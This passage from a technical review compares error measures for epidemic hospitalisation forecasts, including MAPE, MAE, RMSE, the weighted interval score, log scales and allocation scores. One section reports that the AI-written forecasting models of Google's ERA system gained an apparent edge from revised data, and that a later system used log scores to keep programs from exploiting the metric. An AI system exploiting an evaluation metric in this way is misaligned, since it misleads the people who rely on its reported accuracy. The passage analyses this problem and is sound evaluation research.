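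The effect can be much larger near a possible peak. Say a forecaster gives a 60% chance that admissions will be 2,000 in four weeks and a 40% chance that the wave will have turned and admissions will be 500. The median is 2,000 and the mean is 1,400, which matches neither outcome. The best report for MAPE is 500, with an expected MAPE of 45%, compared with 120% for 2,000. It remains the best report for MAPE as long as the probability of a turn is above 20%, so a forecaster who wants a low MAPE does best to predict a turn even if they think it probably won't happen.

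### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changes from day to day, and the values average about 1. A "statistician" knows the process exactly and reports the true mean for each day. An "optimist" always reports 5 and a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows as much as the statistician but reports the best number for each measure.

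| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error, as a multiple of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The pessimist, who ignores all the data, beats the statistician on both absolute and percentage error, though by only about 1% on absolute error. Mr. Bayes has the same knowledge as the statistician but reports the median of the distribution, which is 0.455 times its mean. The median is the right number to report for absolute error, and on that measure Mr. Bayes beats the pessimist by about 10%.

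Under percentage error, there is no sensible number to report here. Values close to zero are so common that the average of $1/y$ is infinite, and smaller reports get better expected scores. Mr. Bayes therefore reports 0.0000000001 and gets an error of 100%.

Statewide admissions in a surge are far less erratic than this asset. But any forecast of zero has a MAPE of exactly 100%, so, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out, it scores better than any forecast with a MAPE above that. The persistence baseline had a MAPE of 131% at 28 days in the Omicron wave, so a forecast of zero admissions in every state would have had a better MAPE.

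### How the gap widens over four weeks

Errors in admissions forecasts are roughly multiplicative, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of admissions follows a bell curve, is a natural model. Write $m$ for the median and $s$ for the standard deviation of the logarithm. The best reports are then:

- for RMSE, the mean, $m\,e^{s^2/2}$
- for MAE, the median, $m$
- for MAPE, the (−1)-median, $m\,e^{-s^2}$

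The last result holds because dividing a lognormal density by $y$ shifts the bell curve for the logarithm down by $s^2$ without changing its width. Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* gives a very uncertain case, with $s = 1$ and a median of 2.7, where the best number to report is 4.5 for squared error and 1.0 for percentage error.

Now let the median be 1,000 admissions at every horizon, and let $s$ grow by 0.15 a week, as it would if the forecaster were unsure of a constant growth rate:

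| Weeks ahead | $s$ | Best for RMSE | Best for MAE | Best for MAPE | Chance that admissions exceed the MAPE report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1,011 | 1,000 | 978 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1,046 | 1,000 | 914 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1,107 | 1,000 | 817 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1,197 | 1,000 | 698 | 73% |

The gap between the numbers to report under RMSE and MAPE grows from just over 30 admissions to about 500, much faster than the uncertainty, because the formulas contain the square of $s$. If the uncertainty came from independent weekly shocks instead, $s$ would only double over the four weeks, to 0.30, and the week-4 numbers would be 1,046 for RMSE and 914 for MAPE.

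For comparison, CDC's October 2026 ensemble forecast for two weeks after the latest data had a 95% interval that corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.21. Its median was 3,600 national admissions, so the best number to report would be about 3,700 under RMSE and 3,400 under MAPE. The difference is modest, but it would usually be larger for single states because their forecasts are less certain.

The choice of report has a large effect on the expected scores at week 4 of the example:

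| Report | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 (mean) | **788** | 565 | 67% |
| 1,000 (median) | 812 | **541** | 54% |
| 698 ((−1)-median) | 933 | 607 | **45%** |

All three rows come from the same forecaster with the same beliefs. The median is a good compromise between MAE and RMSE, since its RMSE is only 3% above the lowest possible, but its MAPE is about 20% above the lowest possible. At week 1 the choice hardly matters, since the median has an expected MAPE of 12.1% and the best report has 11.9%.

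### Choosing models by MAPE

Tofallis warns in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy* that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. A forecaster can therefore lower their expected MAPE without any new information by reporting a smaller number. In the week-4 example, cutting the median forecast by 10% lowers the expected MAPE from 54% to 49% and raises the expected MAE by only about 1%.

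A model with less information can even have a lower expected MAPE. Suppose one model has an $s$ of 0.60 at week 4 and reports its median, while a second model has less information, so that its $s$ is 0.70, but reports its (−1)-median. The second model's expected MAPE is 52%, compared with 54% for the first. Its expected MAE would be higher than the first model's whatever number it reported.

This bias is awkward for hospitals because planners who used the week-4 forecast reported under MAPE as their central estimate would have a 73% chance of seeing more patients than they expected.

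*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* ranks models by MAPE in each wave. In the first wave, the best model had a MAPE of 14%, and only four models beat both of the study's baselines. MAPE alone can't show how much of a model's advantage came from better information and how much from lower forecasts. A simple check would be to count how often the observed value exceeded each model's forecast. If the forecasts are medians, this should happen about half the time over many waves, although the share in a single wave can be far from half by chance.

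The usual fixes for MAPE don't remove the problem. To handle zeros, *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* uses a version with a separate penalty for weeks when the count is zero. The best number to report under that version is never above the (−1)-median, and it is often zero when counts are low. Symmetric MAPE instead favours the higher of two forecasts that miss by the same amount. If the outcome is 10, a forecast of 9 has a symmetric error of 10.5%, while a forecast of 11 has one of 9.5%.

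### Training on one measure, scoring on another

Modellers make the same choice, often without noticing, when they pick the loss function that a model minimises in training. The neural network of Wang and colleagues minimises the quantile loss, which for a quantile level $q$ is

$$L_q(y,\hat y) = q\,(y-\hat y)_+ + (1-q)\,(\hat y-y)_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. At $q = 0.5$ this is half the absolute error, so training pulls the network's central forecast towards the median. Converting admissions to rates per head doesn't change that, because dividing a state's admissions by its population divides the median by the same number.

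The network's central forecast is a median, which suits MAE, so its MAPE and RMSE are probably higher than they could have been. The same is true of the hub ensembles, whose central forecasts are also medians. Because reporting medians affects both the network and the ensembles, it probably explains little of the network's lead, though the effect is larger for whichever is less certain.

Training on MAPE would match the evaluation better but would bias the model's forecasts low. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) compares curves fitted by MAPE and by MAE, and the MAPE curves lie closer to zero. Adding a large constant to every outcome makes the MAPE and MAE curves converge, because the uncertainty becomes small relative to the level.

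*N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) proposes a correction that weights percentage errors differently for forecasts that are too low and too high, with the weight $\tau$ tuned on held-out data. Setting $\tau = 0.5$ gives ordinary MAPE, and a higher value raises the forecasts. In the lognormal example, the forecast returns to the median when $\tau$ is 0.56 at week 1 and 0.73 at week 4. Using a single $\tau$ for all four weeks would therefore make forecasts too low at some horizons or too high at others.

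Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argue that matching the training loss to the evaluation measure is impractical because people use the same forecast for many purposes, and that there is little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. A later large-scale study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), found that average ranks differed only slightly between measures, especially between measures of the same type.

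These findings are compatible with Gneiting's argument. When uncertainty is small, the best numbers to report under the three measures are nearly the same, and if every method reports a median, MAPE penalises them all similarly for it. Neither condition is safe to assume four weeks ahead in an epidemic, when uncertainty is large and some models may have been tuned for MAPE while others were not. The general evidence is therefore more reassuring for one-week forecasts than for four-week ones.

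### Naming the target in advance

Gneiting suggests that the evaluator either announce the measure beforehand, so that each forecaster can work out the best number to report, or ask for a particular summary, such as the median, and use a measure that this summary minimises. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, recommend first choosing the summary to suit its purpose, then choosing a training loss and an evaluation score that both fit it.

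Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that the first COVID-19 hub would judge point forecasts by absolute error, so teams should report the median. They advise caution with MAPE because it rewards reporting values that are obscure and hard to interpret. *hubEvals* (Krystalli, Reich and colleagues, 2026), a software package for scoring hub forecasts, applies absolute error by default to forecasts labelled as medians.

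A researcher who ranks those medians by MAPE or RMSE is judging them by a measure the teams were not trying to minimise. Gneiting describes a similar conflict at the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates by both RMSE and MAPE. He calls minimising both with one set of estimates an impossible task. If a competition uses several measures that require different summaries, he recommends letting participants submit a separate point forecast for each measure.

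Evaluators can also choose the number for each measure themselves if they have the predictive distributions. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) takes the median of each model's distribution when scoring by absolute error and the (−1)-median when scoring by MAPE. The 23 quantiles in hub submissions include the median, but evaluators would have to approximate the (−1)-median and the mean, which is the summary for RMSE. The mean is especially uncertain because it depends on outcomes beyond the highest quantile.

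The median minimises expected MAE, but another summary is sometimes more useful. State means always add up to the national mean, but state medians need not add up to the national median. If 50 states each have a median of 100 admissions and an $s$ of 0.60, the medians sum to 5,000, but if the states' outcomes are independent, the median of the national total is close to 6,000. The median can also be uninformative in places with very few admissions. If weekly admissions follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.6, the median is zero, so always forecasting zero gives the lowest expected MAE.

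A hospital deciding how many staff to call in may need a different number. If being unprepared for an admission is four times as bad as preparing for one that never comes, the best single number is the 0.8 quantile, or about 1,660 admissions in week 4 of the example. That is well above the best number to report under MAE, MAPE or RMSE.

Even after an evaluator has named the median, the weighting of large and small targets remains open. Gneiting sets out a whole family of scores that the median minimises. Apart from a constant factor, they have the form

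$$|g(\hat y) - g(y)|$$

where $g$ is any increasing function. If $g(y) = y$, the score is the absolute error, and if $g(y) = \log y$, it depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. Both call for the same report, but they can rank models differently because they give different weights to the same misses. Bracher and colleagues prefer to give large targets more weight, on the grounds that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should cost more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That is a judgement about which errors matter, and a forecaster's choice of summary can't settle it.

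## Do probabilistic and log-scale scores remove the disagreement?

Forecast hubs avoid the question of which single number to report by scoring the whole predictive distribution. They usually use the weighted interval score (WIS), which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater data, calls the de facto standard in the field. The WIS removes one cause of disagreement between rankings, because every team submits the same set of quantile levels and does best by giving the values it believes. Evaluators still have to decide how much weight large and small outbreaks should get. They can shift that weight by taking logarithms before scoring, and some models then move a long way up or down the ranking.

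### The weighted interval score

An 80% prediction interval runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. Write $l$ and $u$ for its lower and upper ends, $y$ for the observed count and $\alpha$ for the probability the forecaster leaves outside the interval, here 0.2. The interval score is

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)_+ + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)_+$$

where the plus sign again means that negative values count as zero. The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are penalties for an observation below or above it, and they are steeper for intervals that claim more certainty.

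The WIS combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$. With the weights that Bracher and colleagues recommend, it is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{2K+1}\left(|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a team forecasts a median of 900 admissions with an 80% interval from 700 to 1,200, and 1,300 patients are admitted. The interval is 500 wide and the observation lies 100 above it, so the interval score is $500 + 10 \times 100 = 1{,}500$. The median missed by 400. With one interval, the WIS is $(400 + 0.2 \times 1{,}500)/3$, or 233. A team with the same median but a narrower interval, from 850 to 950, would have had a worse score of 373 because the observation lies 350 above that interval.

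The 23 quantiles used by US hubs are the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals. If a team set all 23 to the same number, its WIS would equal its absolute error. The WIS is therefore measured in admissions, like MAE, and gives the same emphasis to large outbreaks. In a state a tenth of the size, a median of 90, an interval from 70 to 120 and an outcome of 130 give a WIS of 23. This forecast and the one for the larger state are equally wrong in proportion, but the larger state adds ten times as much to the average.

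Bosse and colleagues fitted an equation to two-week-ahead forecasts of European cases. Under this equation, a forecast of 100,000 cases gets on average about 3,200 times the WIS of a forecast of 10, so an average of the two scores depends almost entirely on the larger forecast.

Probabilistic scores can also disagree with each other. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is not computed on log-transformed counts. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31 with one that has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. If the outcome is 190, the first forecast has the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. The second has the better WIS, 88 against 104, because its quantiles were closer to the outcome. The second was probably more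 useful for planning hospital beds because its 95% quantile was 128 rather than 118, although both were far too low.

Bosse and colleagues note that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the same for counts as for their logarithms, so the choice of scale doesn't affect which forecaster ranks higher. But evaluators can't calculate the score from 23 quantiles without guessing the shape of the distribution between and beyond them, and one outcome that a forecaster considered almost impossible can severely worsen that forecaster's average for the season.

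### Taking logarithms first

Bosse and colleagues suggest taking the logarithm of every quantile and of the observed count, then computing the WIS as usual. On the log scale, the large state's median in the example misses by 0.368, its interval is 0.539 wide, and the observation lies 0.080 above the interval. The score is $(0.368 + 0.2 \times (0.539 + 10 \times 0.080))/3$, or 0.21, and the small state's score is identical.

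A log-scale score depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual number, so forecasting double that number scores the same as forecasting half of it. If 100 patients arrive, point forecasts of 200 and 50 both have a log error of 0.69, but their absolute errors are 100 and 50 patients, and their percentage errors are 100% and 50%. Because the log error is the growth-rate error multiplied by the number of weeks, the score also measures how well a team predicted the epidemic's growth.

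Teams don't have to change their submissions to be scored on the log scale. Taking logarithms preserves order, so each quantile of the logged distribution is the logarithm of the original quantile. A team still gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes.

That guarantee fails if the evaluator computes the WIS first and then takes its logarithm. Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes whose logarithm had a standard deviation of 1 and found that a forecaster could get the best average score by reporting 0.9, so this order rewards overconfidence. Dividing each score by the observed count, as MAPE does, can also break the guarantee.

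Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add a small number $a$, the offset, to every forecast and observation. The choice matters when counts are low. Here are the log errors for two point forecasts, one of 3 admissions in a place that has none and one of 3,000 in a state that has 1,000:

| Offset $a$ | Forecast 3, observed 0 | Forecast 3,000, observed 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.01 | 1.10 |
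| 1 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.69 |

The offset added to counts before taking logs controls how much small outbreaks affect the score. With the common offset of 1, predicting three admissions when there are none is penalised more than predicting three times the true size of a surge. With an offset of 1,000, the score behaves almost as it would on raw counts. In the European data, Bosse and colleagues found that an offset of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight, while an offset of ten times the median count let the large countries dominate again. As a rule of thumb, they say that the offset makes little difference to counts more than five times its size and a negligible difference to counts more than 50 times its size. They used 1, partly by convention.

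Low counts cause a second difficulty, because an interval that reaches zero becomes very wide on the log scale. With an offset of 1, an interval from 0 to 40 is 3.7 wide, while one from 80 to 120 is 0.4 wide. A forecast with a wide interval can therefore score very poorly for a small place when admissions are low.

Taking square roots instead of logarithms gives large outbreaks more weight than the log scale does, but less than raw counts do. In theory, square roots equalise average scores across outbreak sizes when the only uncertainty is random noise in the counts, and logarithms do so when uncertainty grows in proportion to the outbreak. The European data were much closer to the second case. In the fitted equations for cases two weeks ahead, the average log-scale score for a forecast of 10 was only about twice the score for a forecast of 100,000.

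### How the European rankings changed

Bosse and colleagues scored seven models from the European hub on both scales, including the hub's ensemble and its baseline. Each model had forecast cases and deaths in all 32 countries, at all four horizons, on at least 46 dates. The researchers excluded about 13% of the observations as anomalies. They also excluded a few extremely inaccurate forecasts (less than 0.2% of any model's total), which they say a normal evaluation should keep. Keeping those forecasts would probably have widened the difference between the scales, because one extremely high forecast can dominate an average score on raw counts.

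For a single target, the two scales usually ranked the models in much the same order. MAE, MAPE and RMSE always agree on the ranking for a single target, but these two scales can disagree when one model is too low and the other too high, and only then. If 1,000 patients arrive, a forecast of 600 is closer than one of 1,500 in admissions (an error of 400 against 500) but further away on the log scale (0.51 against 0.41).

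When Bosse and colleagues averaged over many dates and countries, the models' relative scores differed considerably between the two scales, although the ensemble came first on both, for cases and for deaths. Among the case forecasts, the relative scores of the ILM-EKF model and the baseline changed the most. ILM-EKF did better on the log scale, where its overshoots were penalised less, while the baseline did worse because its intervals often included zero.

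In the forecasts for Germany, a large share of the ensemble's total score on raw counts came from forecasts that kept rising after a peak had passed. These mattered much less on the log scale, where the worst scores tended to come when the ensemble missed the start of an upswing, as it did in July 2021. Suppose one forecast stays at 20 while admissions rise from 20 to 60, and another predicts 1,300 admissions at a peak of 1,000. The overshoot is 7.5 times as large an error as the missed upswing on raw counts (300 against 40), but on the log scale the missed upswing is the larger error, by a factor of about four (1.10 against 0.26).

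The two scales also agreed less as the horizon lengthened, both for single forecasts and for the models' overall scores, so the choice of scale matters more for forecasts further ahead. Agreement probably falls partly because relative errors grow with the horizon. In the earlier example, one forecast's growth rate is 0.1 a week too low. After one week, the two scales rank it differently against a competing high forecast only if that forecast is between about 9.5% and 10.5% too high. After four weeks, the range widens to between 33% and 49%.

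### Influenza admissions on two scales

The European study covered cases and deaths, but Mathis and colleagues made the same comparison for influenza admissions in the United States, adding one to every count before taking logarithms. They report relative WIS, which compares each model with the baseline and adjusts for missing forecasts, so that a value below 1 beats the baseline. These are the top five models of 2022–23 and the five that changed sides of the baseline:

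| Model | Relative WIS, counts | Relative WIS, logs |
|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| PSI-DICE | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| UGA_flucast-OKeeffe | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

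The same five models lead on both scales, so Mathis and colleagues' conclusion that the change of scale made no notable difference to performance holds at the top of the table, but not further down. JHU_IDD-CovidSP, a mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins University, rose from last of 18 to sixth, and CEPH-Rtrend_fluH fell from tenth to sixteenth. Of the 17 models other than the baseline, five were better than the baseline on one scale and worse on the other, so the choice of scale would change whether they seemed worth running by that test.

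The Johns Hopkins model also had by far the highest MAE, at 175 admissions against the baseline's 80. Since it still scored well on the log scale, it must have been fairly close in proportion most of the time but made some very large misses where admissions were high. These misses were probably overshoots, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than the observed count. They extended beyond a few large states, as the model scored worse than the baseline on raw counts in more than two-thirds of the places it forecast. A few weeks of severe overshooting in many states at once would fit these figures best.

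For 2021–22, the table in Mathis and colleagues shows that rankings below the top five differed between the two scales, although their text says every team ranked the same on both. SGroup-SIkJalpha, for example, improved from 1.70 to 1.24, overtaking several models, and two others moved from just behind the baseline to just ahead of it.

They had expected the log scale to matter more in 2022–23, when admissions rose steeply in the autumn. One explanation they give is that hardly any model caught the start of the rise, so none could gain much from a score that rewards catching it. Another is that the long, quiet end of the season raised every model's log-scale score.

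### Which outbreaks should count most?

Bracher and colleagues favour the extra weight on large outbreaks because those matter most to public health. Bosse and colleagues reply that this leaves little weight for predicting an upswing while numbers are still low, which may be when decision-makers need a forecast. But Bracher also co-wrote the second paper, which recommends using the log scale alongside raw counts.

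The case for scoring counts is strongest when harm is proportional to the number of patients a hospital didn't expect. A shortage of 300 beds is worse than a shortage of 40, whatever the percentages. But a forecast can also help a hospital in later weeks, and absolute error doesn't measure that benefit. If a hospital learns in time that admissions will triple from 20 to 60, being ready for the 40 extra patients that week is a small part of the benefit. Most of it comes later, if the rise continues and the hospital has already found staff.

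The log scale has the opposite problem. Predicting a rise from 20 to 60 earns the same credit whether or not the rise continues, and places with hardly any patients influence the ranking as much as California. Bosse and colleagues suggest that evaluators could combine scores from several scales, explicitly weighting the qualities users care about. Readers could then see the judgement behind a ranking, although someone would still have to choose the weights.

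*Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026), which evaluated hospital forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), found a similar conflict. One machine-learning method, adaptive XGBoost, followed the course of RSV most closely across four horizons, while another, random forest, had the lower MAE for influenza at several horizons. The paper argues that planners need both close tracking and low error, because a model can track a surge and still get the number of patients wrong, or have a low average error and miss the timing.

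### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

Another way to settle the weights is to start from a decision. Suppose that each staffed bed costs a hospital 1 unit whether or not a patient fills it, and each patient without a bed costs 5. If the hospital prepares $x$ beds and $y$ patients arrive, its loss is

$$C x + L\,(y-x)_+$$

with $C=1$ and $L=5$. As in the earlier staffing example, the best choice is the 0.8 quantile, and for other costs it is the quantile at level $1 - C/L$. Say one model has a median of 1,100 and a 0.8 quantile of 1,200, a second has a median of 1,000 and a 0.8 quantile of 1,500, and 1,400 patients arrive. The first model has the smaller absolute error, 300 against 400. But a hospital that followed it would lose 2,200 units, compared with 1,500 for a hospital that followed the second.

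*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) points out that the WIS can be derived from the same reasoning, by averaging over many hospitals with different costs. But its usual weights treat all quantile levels equally. Its designers chose them to approximate an established score for full distributions, not to match any public health decision. An evaluator who knows that shortages are worse than spare beds could give the upper quantiles more weight, and the score would still reward honest forecasts.

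Gerding and colleagues developed a score for a different decision, in which an official must divide a fixed supply, such as ventilators, among several places. Given a forecast, the official minimises the expected shortage by making the chance of running out equal everywhere. The allocation score is the shortage that actually results from this division, minus the shortage that would have occurred even with a perfect forecast.

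For example, suppose a forecast gives exponentially distributed need in two places, with means of 100 and 400. If the supply is 1,000, the best division under that forecast is 200 and 800. If the actual needs are 100 and 1,000, the second place is 200 short. Total need exceeded supply by 100, so that much of the shortage was unavoidable, and the allocation score is the remaining 100.

A forecast of 200 and 800 would have led to the same division and the same score. The allocation score mainly measures how well a model predicts the relative sizes of outbreaks. A model that is 50% too low everywhere can do very well on it, although it would do badly on both raw counts and logs.

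Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to the first COVID-19 hub's forecasts of daily admissions, made 14 days ahead during the Omicron wave, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units for the 50 states and Washington, D.C. For 3 January 2022, when 19,581 patients entered hospital, the CU-select model had the best allocation score of ten models but only the fourth-best WIS. Its forecasts were too low, but their relative sizes across states were roughly right. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS and the third-worst allocation score, because using its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

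Over 13 weeks, the two scores agreed better. These are the averages, lower being better on both:

| Method | Allocation score | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Allocation by population | 464 | none |
| Trained ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Persistence baseline | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 707 | 116 |
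| JHUAPL-Gecko | 929 | 110 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

The same four models lead on both scores, in a different order. Only the hub ensemble did better than dividing the supply by population (second row), which requires no forecast, and its advantage was just 75 units a day out of 15,000. The other three models also beat the persistence baseline on WIS, but for this decision they would have been less useful than dividing by population.

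This was an illustration, and its result depends on the setting. The score is highest when supply is close to need, because how supplies are divided hardly matters when there is far too little or far too much. The analysis assumes that each admission needs one unit, and it leaves out fairness and transport costs. It also had to reconstruct full distributions from the submitted quantiles, and the teams didn't know they would be scored this way. As with point forecasts, a fair contest would announce the score before teams submit. Gerding and colleagues suggest that hubs could ask teams to submit allocations directly.

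### Other ways to rescale error

Several measures are meant to make errors comparable without logarithms. Of these, the symmetric MAPE, which divides each miss by the average of forecast and observation, is the closest to the log scale. If a forecast is double or half the outcome, the symmetric MAPE is 67% and the log error is 0.69. Bosse and colleagues found that the two stay close up to a factor of two or three. They differ more for larger misses because the symmetric MAPE can't exceed 200%. If no patients arrive, for example, a forecast of 1 gets the same 200% as a forecast of 1,000.

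The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a model's MAE by the average error that a simple forecast, such as persistence, made on earlier data from the same place. Within one place it ranks models exactly as MAE does, because every model has the same divisor. Across places, it gives more weight to those where past admissions changed little. If a state's admissions used to change by 5 a week, a miss of 100 gives a scaled error of 20, but if they used to change by 50, the same miss gives 2. The size of these past changes is a poor predictor of how hard the next surge will be to forecast.

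Long runs of zeros can make symmetric MAPE and MASE unstable. For this reason, Panja and colleagues left out symmetric MAPE for one of their dengue datasets, and MASE for COVID-19 in Chile and Canada at the medium and long horizons.

In 2023, Marshall and colleagues proposed the weighted contextual interval score, which adapts the WIS to a user's needs through a threshold for how large an error can be before the forecast stops being useful. This makes the purpose of the evaluation explicit, but it also makes the ranking depend on the threshold. Gerding and colleagues also object that the score's designers appealed to usefulness only informally and did not derive the score from a specific decision.

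### AI-written models and the average WIS

Researchers now use average WIS to build models as well as to compare them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program, and a search procedure chooses which versions to develop further based on their scores. For COVID-19 admissions, the score was average WIS.

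In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, Aygün and colleagues had ERA choose a model for each forecasting period based on results from the preceding six weeks. The chosen models had an average WIS of 26 across 52 states and territories, compared with 29 for the CDC's hub ensemble. The researchers also report that 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble, but that comparison covers only three forecast dates.

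Their main results rank the models on raw counts, not on a log scale. They also show that ERA's forecasts had a lower WIS than the ensemble's in most states, so the advantage didn't come only from a few large states. It may still have come from a few busy weeks, because each state's average depends mostly on its peak.

In a reanalysis, *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) report that forecasts from a single date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of the total difference in WIS, and that nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and date accounted for 20%. Those nine were the ones where the latest count available to the hub's teams was later revised the most. The teams had forecast from the faulty counts, while ERA had used the corrected ones.

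Bracher and Funk then grouped all the forecasts by how much the latest count changed:

| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data had hardly changed, ERA's models were no better than the ensemble. Bracher and Funk conclude that corrected data explain virtually the whole 11% advantage. The evidence for a large effect is strong, but "virtually the whole" may slightly overstate it. An 8% advantage is a lot to attribute to corrections of 1% to 5%, unless corrections to earlier weeks, which this grouping ignores, also helped.

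Ranking the models on a log scale would not have revealed this problem. A correction of more than a quarter is also large in relative terms, so ERA would still have had its unfair advantage.

Google's team has since removed the problem by forecasting in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of AI-written models that the team entered in the influenza, COVID-19 and RSV hubs during the 2025–26 season. The ensemble matched or beat CDC's ensembles, and Bracher and Funk report that it topped the leader boards for all three diseases. According to an online summary of the paper, the new system used log-scale scores in its search for models, to prevent programs from exploiting the metric. On raw counts, a program can improve its score a great deal by forecasting a few large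 states well at their peak, even if it forecasts poorly everywhere else. Log-scale scores make that improvement much smaller.

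## How can models be compared across waves of different size?

From one wave to the next, the same model can improve by one measure and get worse by another. Wang and colleagues tested their neural network in both the Delta and Omicron waves of COVID-19. These are its errors, averaged over 28 days:

| Neural network | Delta | Omicron | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, daily admissions | 44.1 | 65.7 | +49% |
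| RMSE, daily admissions | 88.2 | 111.7 | +27% |
| WIS | 29.3 | 45.2 | +54% |
| MAPE | 31.1% | 26.7% | −14% |

"Did it get better?" therefore has no single answer. A planner who relied on the network would have been wrong about more patients in Omicron, but by a smaller proportion. An identity connects the two results. Write $p_i = a_i/y_i$ for each miss as a share of the observed count. Then

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{\text{MAPE}}{100} \times \tilde{y}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \frac{\sum p_i\,y_i}{\sum p_i}$$

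Here $\tilde{y}$ is an average of the observed counts that gives more weight to targets with larger percentage errors. Dividing the network's MAE by its MAPE gives a $\tilde{y}$ of 142 admissions a day in Delta and 246 in Omicron, a rise of 74%. MAPE fell by 14%, so MAE rose by a factor of 1.49 (1.74 × 0.856). On this accounting, MAE rose only because admissions were higher.

RMSE rose less than MAE because the network's errors became more similar in size. RMSE was 2.0 times MAE in Delta and 1.7 times in Omicron.

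### Dividing by the baseline's error

A common remedy is to divide a model's error in each wave by the persistence baseline's error in the same wave. The baseline's MAE was 57.2 in Delta and 132.3 in Omicron, so the network's ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.50. Here are the ratios for all three models:

| Model | MAE ratio, Delta | MAE ratio, Omicron | MAPE ratio, Delta | MAPE ratio, Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
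| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Four-week ensemble | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Trained ensemble | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Doubling every count while keeping the percentage errors the same would double both MAEs, so their ratio does not depend on the size of the wave. In Omicron, the network's forecasts were on average half as far off as forecasts that assumed nothing would change. Measured this way, MAE now matches MAPE in showing that the network did better in Omicron.

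But a ratio can fall because the model improved or because the baseline got worse. The baseline's MAPE rose from 42% to 61% in Omicron, so forecasting "no change" was less accurate even relative to the number of hospitalisations. All three models have lower ratios in Omicron on both measures, including the trained ensemble, whose own MAPE rose from 43% to 47%. When every model improves relative to the baseline at once, at least part of the improvement is probably due to the baseline getting worse.

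This effect can be large even when a model's skill is constant. Suppose its one-week forecasts are always 10% too high and the last count was 1,000. If admissions rise by 30%, the model misses by 130 and the baseline by 300, a ratio of 0.43. If they rise by only 5%, the model misses by 105 and the baseline by 50, a ratio of 2.1.

A second reference model helps distinguish the two explanations. The network's MAE was 12% below the four-week ensemble's in Delta and 39% below it in Omicron, so a weak baseline doesn't explain all of the network's gain. This check is also imperfect, because the ensemble changed as teams joined and left the hub.

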